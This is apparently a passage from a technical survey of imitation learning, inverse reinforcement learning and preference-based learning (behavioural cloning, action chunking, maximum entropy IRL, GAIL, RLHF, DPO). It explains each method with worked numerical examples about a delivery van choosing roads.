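Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a learner that cannot avoid making some mistakes must interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. The van's log can show how often the learner would act differently from the driver, but not whether doing so would lead to a short detour or a collision.

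### When many answers are correct

Adding policies until the expert is certainly among them has its own drawback, because log|Π| grows. Joshi and colleagues study this problem in question answering, where a language model trains on one correct answer to each question even though many others would also be correct. They treat a whole answer as a single action, so compounding error does not arise.

Suppose each of 100 questions has ten correct answers, and the expert picks uniformly at random from some subset of them. There are 1,023 possible subsets for each question, so there are 1,023¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and log|Π| is about 693. Learning which correct answers the expert prefers on one question may not help the learner predict her preferences on the next. But the learner only has to give a correct answer, which doesn't require reproducing her preferences.

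Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a limited set of candidate reward functions, each a different account of which answers are correct, and do not restrict how the expert chooses among correct answers. They prove that choosing the policy with the lowest log loss can fail under this assumption. They also give a learner that goes through the demonstrations once. The number of demonstrations it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is only 6.9 for 1,000 candidates, and does not depend on how many answers are correct. That rate holds when the expert's answers are always optimal, and it worsens gradually when they are not.

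Log loss is therefore a good choice when the learner can compactly describe the expert's behaviour. When it can compactly describe only what counts as success, as may be the case for mathematical proofs or working code, copying the expert's distribution of answers is an unnecessarily hard goal. The result depends on the true reward function being among the candidates.

### Continuous actions

A predicted steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. If we count every difference as a mistake, ε is 1 and the earlier bounds are useless, so the theory has to account for how small deviations grow or shrink. If the van drifts 1 mm from the expert's path and its reactions multiply the deviation by 1.1 at every step, it is about 14 metres off after 100 steps. If its reactions instead shrink the deviation by a tenth at every step, new errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 10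 mm.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die away exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. For any learner that outputs a smooth policy depending only on the current state, some of these systems make the error when the policy is run exponentially larger in T than the best achievable error on the expert's data. Adding random noise of a fixed kind to the policy does not help. The result covers behavioural cloning, as well as inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment, so changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid the problem.

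The proof uses two possible systems that respond differently to the same control inputs. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. The learner has too little data to identify which system it is controlling. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert. Any policy that copies the demonstrations closely enough destabilises one of the systems. A learner given the system's dynamics could avoid this, although the computation might be very slow.

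This worst-case result concerns specially constructed problems, and most real robots may be easier to control. In a simulation of one such problem, behavioural cloning with squared error built up large deviations. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time did better still. Applying no control was worse at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

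Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the system is unstable when left alone, demonstrations alone cannot prevent errors from compounding exponentially in the worst case, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. They find that plain behavioural cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over nearby states.

### Blocks of actions and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two changes already common in robotics can restore good bounds. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a block of actions and executes them before observing the state again.

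Executing actions in blocks works if the system is stable without corrections from the policy. Suppose the policy's reaction to each new observation can multiply a deviation by 5, and the system then shrinks the deviation to 0.8 of its size at each step. Observing at every step can multiply the deviation by 5 × 0.8 = 4 each time. Observing every eight steps multiplies it by at most 5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.84, so the deviation shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough blocks, the total squared error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on T. The required block length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Predicting a block but executing only its first action does not give this guarantee.

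Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy commands. For systems that don't, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions that the system executes during some demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recording shows how the expert recovers. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because otherwise the learner sees only paths that have drifted from the expert's normal one. If the expert and the system are both smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, this method prevents errors from compounding exponentially. Unlike DAgger, it takes only one round of data collection.

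On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, which can use its labels on the poor states that early policies reach.

### Why action blocks help in practice

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compare action chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on observations from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so the comparison can test the common explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions.

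Their theorems concern deterministic systems in which neither the state nor the action magnifies a deviation on its own. If the van is off course by d, a policy that reacts to the current state can choose an action that is also off by d, which makes the next deviation as large as 2d. After T steps, the deviation can be 2^T times its original size. If the policy instead chooses a block of k actions at deviation d, each step adds at most d, so the deviation is at most (k + 1)d at the end of the block and grows by a factor of at most (k + 1)^(T/k) over the whole run. For T = 20 and k = 10, that factor is 121 instead of about a million. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for the delayed policy. Both policies benefit because they rely on an earlier observation, made when less error had built up.

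The loss grows much more slowly when each action directly commands the robot's next position. It is then proportional to T² for an ordinary policy and at most proportional to T²/k for blocks and delays.

The experiments testing the theory used diffusion policies trained on human demonstrations of simulated tasks from two benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates as percentages.

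| Tasks | Ordinary policy | Blocks of actions | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, the delayed policy does about as well as blocks, or better, which is evidence that making fewer decisions isn't essential. Part of the gain comes from how people behave. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused at the handle before pulling. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so an ordinary policy learns to wait or pull at random, while a delayed one can reproduce the pause. Across Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action best. But blocks also helped on tasks where the ordinary policy predicted the demonstrator's actions just as well, which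 suggests that blocks reduce compounding error too.

A fixed delay performs much worse than blocks on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit ensembling. A policy trained on blocks learns to predict an action from the current observation, from the previous one and so on, and using all these predictions over a run is like combining several models. Choosing the delay at random at each step also uses all the predictions, and it closed most of the gap. Random delay still trails blocks by about three points on both Robomimic tasks in the table, more than the reported standard errors would easily explain.

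Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the demonstrator's use of memory. Across four simulated tasks, they compared experts that acted only on the current state with experts that also used the past. When the expert used only the current state, the policy worked best if it observed again after every action. On a furniture assembly task, reducing compounding error with a variant of DAgger changed the best block length much less than changing the expert did. Long blocks also stopped helping once the policy could see enough of its own history.

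This conflicts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who found that longer blocks helped on Tool Hang even with an expert that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's training set was too small, which would make copying errors larger. It had 100 demonstrations, while theirs had at least 200 per task. They also note that Zhang's expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only its successes can make the remaining actions depend on the past. If training set size explains the disagreement, preventing compounding error is a stronger reason to use blocks when demonstrations are scarce, and giving the policy a longer memory may work better when they are plentiful.

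## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Unlike a cloned policy, a reward can guide a planner at junctions the expert never reached. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where retracing the expert's path would not work because the other cars are in different places on every trip, but avoiding them always matters just as much. A reward also lets a learner combine trips to different places as evidence of the same priorities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that taxi drivers around Pittsburgh weigh the features of a road the same way wherever they are going, so one set of weights could cover every trip.

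Many rewards can explain the same trips, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they choose between them.

### The condition for a reward to explain a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and number the actions so that the expert takes action 1 everywhere. R is the list of rewards, P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's action, P_a is the same table for another action a, and I is the identity matrix. In the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives, the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a and in every state,

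(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

(I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …, which is the reward now plus the expected discounted reward at each later step, or the value of each state under the expert's policy. Multiplying it by P₁ gives the average value of the next state after the expert's action, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same for the alternative. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to a better next state than the expert's action does. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the fact that an optimal action maximises R(s) plus the discounted value of the next state, where R(s) drops out because it is the same for every action.

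For the van, this means w must be at least 3. If the learner doesn't know the penalty for a minute either, and calls it u, the requirements become w ≥ 3u against the side street and w ≥ 2u against Market Street. Both hold when u and w are zero. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behavior. Kim and colleagues point out that a constant reward has the same defect, and that a solver may return one if nothing else rules it out.

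Ng and Russell therefore added preferences among the rewards that pass the test. They favoured small rewards and a large gap between the best action and the next best, and they capped the size of the reward. A linear programme, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can find the reward that best meets these preferences. With u fixed at 1, the van's gap is w − 3, so maximising it sets w to whatever cap the programmer chose. Adding a penalty of more than 1 per unit of w sets w to 3 instead, though the driver's behaviour is the same in both cases.

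### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding her reward. They define a policy's feature expectations μ(π) as the expected discounted total of each feature over a run. For a reward that is linear in the features, with weights w, the expected return is the weighted sum of these totals, written w · μ(π). Let μ_E be the expert's totals. If the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, and the weights form a vector of length at most 1, then

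|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ (length of w) × (distance between μ(π) and μ_E) ≤ ε

This holds for any such weights, including the true ones. The algorithm for finding a close enough policy goes as follows:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
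4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, at least one policy on the list has a return within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. A designer can inspect the list and pick one, or the agent can choose a policy at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the expert's.

The number of demonstrations the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible return, it requires about 12,000 demonstrations for a 95% probability of success. In practice, far fewer can be enough. In a highway simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five, though the researchers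 judged this by eye and chose the final policies by inspection. For the car-hitting style, it learned a positive weight on collisions, which fits the demonstrations, but the guarantee covers only the return, not the weights.

Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, looks for a single reward under which the demonstrations beat every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart and colleagues criticize it because such a reward may not exist when the expert is imperfect. If a driver takes the main road on nine trips and the side street on one, no value of w makes both roads clear winners, because even at w = 3, where they tie, the margin is zero.

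### Keeping a range of answers

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to every candidate reward. It starts from a prior, the probabilities before any demonstrations, and updates them with the softmax rule. Here the rule applies to optimal action values, so P(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)).

Suppose w is 2, 5 or 8, equally likely at first, and the true value is 5. After ten trips on the main road, the probability is 77% for 8, 23% for 5 and almost zero for 2. A driver with w = 8 would hardly ever make a mistake, so a perfect record fits 8 better than 5, but the learner still can't rule out 5.

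Computing the optimal values for each candidate reward means solving the whole planning problem again. Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated the Bayesian approach only in fairly simple settings.

### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Feature matching leaves open which policy to choose. If blocks were the only feature, always taking the side street would match alternating between the main road and market street, since both average one block per trip. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories with the greatest entropy among those that match the expert's features. When actions have certain outcomes, this is the softmax rule applied to whole trajectories:

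P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′

The weights that satisfy the match are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable, so the learner can find them by climbing the log-likelihood. For one demonstration this is

log P(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

Let R(τ) be the sum of θᵢfᵢ(τ), where fᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the trajectory and θᵢ is its weight. As θᵢ increases, R(τ) changes at the rate fᵢ(τ). Log Z changes at the rate

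(1/Z) × the sum of exp(R(τ′)) fᵢ(τ′) = the sum of P(τ′) fᵢ(τ′)

which is the average of feature i under the model. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

gradient for θᵢ = the expert's average of feature i − the model's average of feature i

The van's reward weight on blocks is −w, so the sign of the update flips, and w changes in proportion to the model's blocks minus the expert's. Here is one update starting from w = 2.

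| Road | Return | Probability | Blocks | Probability × blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | −12 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Side street | −11 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Market street | −12 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |

The model expects exactly 1 block per trip, and the expert drives through 0, so w rises. With a step size of 0.5 it becomes 2.5. At that value the model expects 0.79 blocks, so the next step takes w to about 2.9. (The weight on minutes stays at −1 throughout. If the learner had to estimate that too, the same rule would push it upwards, because the expert's trips take 12 minutes and the model's average 9.4. The learner would start to conclude that she enjoys long drives.)

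If the expert always takes the main road, her average is 0, but the model's average is positive for every w (0.12 at w = 5 and 0.0009 at w = 10). The gradient therefore never reaches zero, and w rises without limit, although more and more slowly.

A prior can keep the weight w from growing without limit. Ziebart and colleagues use an optimiser that acts much like a penalty on the size of the weights. If the logarithm of the prior falls by 1 for every unit of w, then w settles where the number of trips times the model's expected blocks per trip equals 1. The estimate is 2 after one trip, 5.2 after ten and 7.6 after 100, so it passes close to the true value of 5 only by coincidence. If a driver takes the side street on one trip in ten, the estimate is about 5.2 without any prior, however many trips she makes, because the model can match her average of 0.1 blocks.

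A real road network has far too many trajectories to list. Gleave and Toyer give the equations that avoid this by working backwards from the end of the task:

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the actions

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over the possible next states

The model picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These "soft" values resemble the optimal ones but include a bonus for having alternatives. At w = 2, the best road from the depot earns −11, but the depot's soft value is −10.4 because of this bonus. A forward pass uses the action probabilities to compute how often the model visits each state, which gives its average features. The gradient has the same form when a neural network supplies the reward, but a zero gradient then no longer guarantees equal return.

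The soft equations also correct a flaw in applying the trajectory formula to uncertain outcomes. Suppose a safe road has a return of −2, and a bridge that is equally likely to be open or closed has a return of 0 if open and −20 if closed, for an average of −10. The formula in the 2008 paper weights each choice by the average of exp(return), which is 0.14 for the road and 0.50 for the bridge, so it predicts that the driver takes the bridge 79% of the time. If an ordinary cautious driver takes the road, a learner using this formula would have to explain her choice by supposing that she dislikes bridges. The soft equations average the returns before taking the exponential, which gives the bridge a probability of 0.03%. They maximise causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the driver's choices but not in their outcomes.

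Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, using a map with more than 300,000 road segments. Each model predicted the routes of 7,403 trips it had not trained on.

| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over actions, as in the Bayesian method | 77.7% | 50.8% |
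| Maximum entropy over trajectories | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the costs of roads helped more than the choice between the action model and the trajectory model. The two models give different probabilities to routes that share a first turn. If all three of the van's roads were equally good but two began with the same turn, the action model would give the other road a probability of 1/2, while the trajectory model would give each road 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the action model. But the trajectory model gives full weight to each of several near-identical routes, which brings back the problem of the side street's two lanes.

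### Adversarial imitation

These methods solve a planning problem each time the reward changes, which is slow for a large task and impossible if the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. Using a classifier can avoid this. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from all the policies so far, after which the learner looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, similarly trains two neural networks against each other.

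The classifier's output D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. In the form given in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), training maximises

the average of log D(s, a) over the expert's data + the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the learner's data

For the best possible classifier, the odds D / (1 − D) equal the expert's visit frequency divided by the learner's. The learner can use the logarithm of these odds as its reward. Suppose the driver takes the main road nine times in ten and the side street otherwise, while the learner picks among the three roads at random. The odds are 2.7 for the main road and 0.3 for the side street, so the rewards are about 1 and −1.2. Market street, which the driver never uses, gets a very large negative reward. The learner shifts towards the main road until its frequencies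 equal the driver's, when the odds are 1 and the reward is zero everywhere.

Matching visit frequencies guarantees more than matching a list of features, since the reward can then take any form. But the final classifier contains no reward to reuse. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the classifier to keep one. Yu and colleagues give its form as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

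where π is the learner's policy and training adjusts f. When the learner matches the driver, D is one half and f equals log π(a | s). At the depot, f is −0.1 for the main road and −2.3 for the side street. The difference of 2.2 corresponds to a w of about 5.2, as before. This f is an optimal advantage, though, so it would be out of date after a road closure. AIRL therefore separates f into a reward for each state and a correction for the change in value from one state to the next. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), this structure lets the reward transfer to environments with different dynamics.

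The contest between learner and classifier can fail without any obvious sign. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applies GAIL to a table game in which players steer a peg to hit a ball. Training was stable, and the classifier ended up right 55–60% of the time. A classifier that can't distinguish the learner from the expert is right 50% of the time, so the learner seemed to have almost matched the expert, yet it played poorly. The classifier rated situations as more expert-like the closer the peg was to the ball, which was sensible because the expert's own reward included such a term. But its scores varied too little to guide the learner well. The paper suggests using such a classifier to find useful terms for a hand-written reward, even when it fails as a reward itself.

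### Learning a value function instead

The soft equations also work in reverse. A learner that has Q can compute V and then recover the reward by subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the average of V(s′) over the possible next states

Since Q also determines the policy, a single network can represent both. IQ-Learn (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains Q so that the rewards it implies are high on the expert's actions, while penalizing extreme rewards and keeping the value of the starting state low. This avoids training two networks against each other and planning repeatedly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list a related method, inverse action-value iteration, which solves Q-learning in reverse. In both methods, Q depends on the environment in which it was learned.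 To plan in a new environment, the learner must first recover the reward by subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from Q, which requires knowing or sampling where actions lead in the original environment.

### When it is worth the trouble

Maximum causal entropy maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, which is equivalent to minimising the log loss used in behavioural cloning. But cloning allows any policy its network can represent, while inverse reinforcement learning allows only those that are soft-optimal for some available reward. This difference disappears if the reward can be any function, because setting R(s, a) = log π(a | s) makes every V equal to zero and reproduces any policy π exactly. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this kind of link to argue that language models already learn an implicit reward for each token, or piece of a word, during ordinary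 training on written answers.

The benefit must therefore come from restricting the reward or from knowing more about the environment. Abbeel and Ng's inverse method did both in a test on a 128 by 128 grid. Its reward had only 64 weights, one for each region of the grid, and it used an exact planner with the true transition probabilities. It achieved a return near the expert's with only a few demonstrations, far fewer than a cloning method needed. However, that cloning method acted at random in any cell the expert hadn't visited, and a neural network would probably have generalised better.

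If the learner can practise in the environment, it trains in the states that its own mistakes lead to, which helps limit compounding error. Without such access, the worst-case result of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to inverse reinforcement learning as well as cloning. Collecting data through practice can be expensive or dangerous, so *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) first trains the policy and the reward on demonstrations to reduce the amount of practice needed. Classifiers can also compare sequences of states alone, so, as *TAD* (2026) explains, the demonstrations don't need the recorded actions that cloning requires. *TAD*, which trains robot policies from a teacher's trajectories, also warns that the classifier's accuracy and success at the task can diverge.

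Route planning is still the clearest large-scale success. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. Its method uses a robust but computationally intensive softmax policy for the first part of a route and a faster deterministic planner for the rest. An adjustable horizon sets the switch point. Roads suit inverse reinforcement learning unusually well because the map is known, planning is fast and the destination changes on every trip.

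Some newer work applies these methods to language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to infer a reward for the steps of an expert's written reasoning, because a model trained only to copy such reasoning can do badly once it departs from what the demonstrations cover. Kim and colleagues used their feasible reward sets to fine-tune a language model and report better results than with the methods they compared against.

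Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner that only needs to imitate doesn't have to infer the true reward. Transfer is more demanding, because rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can favour different actions in new situations. Suppose a new road opens that takes the van 6 minutes and passes one pedestrian block. At the true w of 5, its return is −11, which is better than the main road's. The learner whose prior led it to estimate w at 5.2 after ten main-road trips would take the new road at that point, but after 100 trips its estimate has risen to 7.6, and it would stay on the main road.

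## Learning a policy from pairwise comparisons

A learner can infer a reward from comparisons, as it can from demonstrations, and then train a policy on that reward. It can also skip the reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### Fitting a reward model, then a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, run three processes at the same time:

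1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from these runs and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far.

The reward model's loss is the cross-entropy between its predictions and the answers:

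loss = −the sum over pairs of [μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2 and ½ if they called the clips equal, and μ₂ is 1 − μ₁. The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model applied to each clip's total predicted reward. Suppose the person prefers the van's main road to the side street. A reward model with w = 2 gives that answer a probability of 0.27, for a loss of 1.31. At w = 5 the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, so training raises w.

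Suppose the judge clicks on market street by accident when the alternative is the side street. At w = 5 this one answer has a loss of 4.0, which can pull w well away from its true value. People make this kind of mistake at a fairly steady rate, however obvious the better clip is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.05 + 0.9P. The loss from the accidental click falls to 2.7, and no single answer can have a loss above 3.0.

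New pairs are necessary because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover. When the researchers collected answers only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to keep the ball in play indefinitely without trying to score. Updating the reward also makes training harder, because the policy has to adapt to a reward that keeps changing. The researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate these changes, and rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread.

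### Choosing which pairs to ask about

To choose useful questions, Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. They draw ten times as many pairs as they need and ask about those for which the models' predictions vary most. If w is 2, 4 and 8 in the three models, their predicted chances that the main road beats the side street are 27%, 73% and 99%. For the side street against market street, the predictions are 73%, 95% and nearly 100%. The predictions vary more for the first pair, so it is the better one to ask about.

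In some of their tasks, this rule did worse than picking pairs at random. The models may disagree about two behaviours that a good policy would never produce. *UBP2* (2026) therefore favours pairs that score well on both predicted preference and uncertainty, and ranks candidates from all the stored runs instead of a small batch. Another rule picks the question with the highest expected information about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls this the best current rule for rewards with few parameters, but it takes a lot of computation for neural networks, so choosing pairs by disagreement remains popular.

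Even an ensemble can take a lot of compute when its members are language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps one language model frozen, trains several small networks on top of it, and uses the spread of their scores as the measure of uncertainty.

Developers of language models often build pairs by sampling N answers, having a judge pick the best and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such data. In a simplified version, where the rejected answer is an independent sample, an answer's learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among ordinary samples. When there are many possible answers, each unlikely, this is about (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of sampled answers that the answer beats.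 The best answer then scores 0.7 above the median answer if N = 2 and 4.9 above it if N = 8, however much better the judge thinks it is. The learned rewards rank the answers correctly, but the gaps between them partly reflect how the data were collected. A larger N makes each label more informative but leaves middling answers poorly compared, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

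### Direct preference optimisation

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is often a model cloned from answers that people wrote. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise the average, over its own answers y, of

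r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where λ is the penalty weight. (Most papers call it β, which here already stands for the rationality parameter.) The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the reference. The best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange:

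r(x, y) = λ log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective leaves λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π\*.

Suppose the reference policy takes the side street 60% of the time and the main road and market street 20% each. At w = 5 and λ = 1, the best policy takes the main road 71% of the time, the side street 29% and market street 0.2%. At λ = 10, the figures are 25%, 61% and 14%, which is close to the reference policy.

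Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the rearranged equation to write the reward in terms of the policy. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Z(x) therefore cancels, and the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

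−log logistic(λ log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − λ log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, like a classifier, and involves no reinforcement learning.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then 2.7 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one is 1/2.7 times as likely. The implied rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is logistic(0.2) = 0.55, and the loss is 0.60. If people prefer it 88% of the time, the log-ratios have to differ by 20 instead of 2 to match that rate. A difference of 20 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 485 million relative to the reference, so a small λ allows very large changes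 to the policy.

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The weight is 0.45 here and falls to 0.01 once the model predicts the person's choice with 99% confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a language model can start to produce degenerate text.

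Log-ratios of −1 and −3 would also give 0.55. Both answers would then be less likely than before, with the lost probability going to answers that nobody compared. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a single mislabelled pair can also push a log-ratio up without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

### Contrastive preference learning

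DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Two clips of a robot usually begin in different situations, so their Z terms would not cancel. The contrastive preference learning method of Hejna and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from regret. If the objective includes a bonus for randomness with weight α, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

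Under the regret model, a judge scores a segment by the sum of its optimal advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π gives, without discounting,

P(σ⁺ preferred) = logistic(α × the sum of log π(a | s) over σ⁺ − α × the sum of log π(a | s) over σ⁻)

Training minimises the negative log of this probability. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and those in the rejected segment 0.5 and 0.4. With α = 1, the predicted preference is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20) = 0.78.

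If a learner fits the advantages first and derives a policy from them, the fitted scores may not be the optimal advantages of any reward. Learning the policy directly avoids this problem, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1 in every state, and Hejna and colleagues prove that this is enough to make the implied advantages consistent with some reward. They also show that DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

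With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number below 1, so raising the probability of every recorded action lowers the loss. This keeps the policy near the data.

Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks against a two-stage method that learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning to recorded data. With one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received the exact positions of objects, and about equally well on most tasks when the policy received images. The contrastive method trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter as many parameters. The labels, however, came from a script that computed regret, so they fit the method's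 assumption that preferences follow regret.

On four datasets with 100 or 500 real human answers, its results were mixed. It scored 109 against the two-stage method's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels don't follow the regret model, because they came from one person applying rules decided in advance.

### Segment preferences without a reward model

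SP3O, from Assmus and colleagues, also learns from segments that start in different places, but it keeps collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. At each update it runs the current policy, cuts the runs into segments and turns the judges' vote shares into estimated differences in return. It then makes the actions in the better segments more likely, in proportion to those differences, and limits how much one update can change the policy.

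Segments should be neither too short nor too long. For segments of L steps and a budget of N viewed steps, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(L/N), plus γ^(L−1) times the judge's error about the future. With one-step segments, the estimate depends entirely on the judge's guess about what will happen next. With longer segments it depends less on that guess, but fewer segments fit within the same budget. In a simulated running task, the best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

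On three simulated robots, SP3O beat three other methods that don't use a reward model at the longest time horizon, although this result uses the best of the three segment lengths the researchers tried. They also trained a language model to write less toxic text, with toxicity scored automatically. SP3O did better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. When the model wrote longer continuations, SP3O learned faster and the other two learned more slowly.

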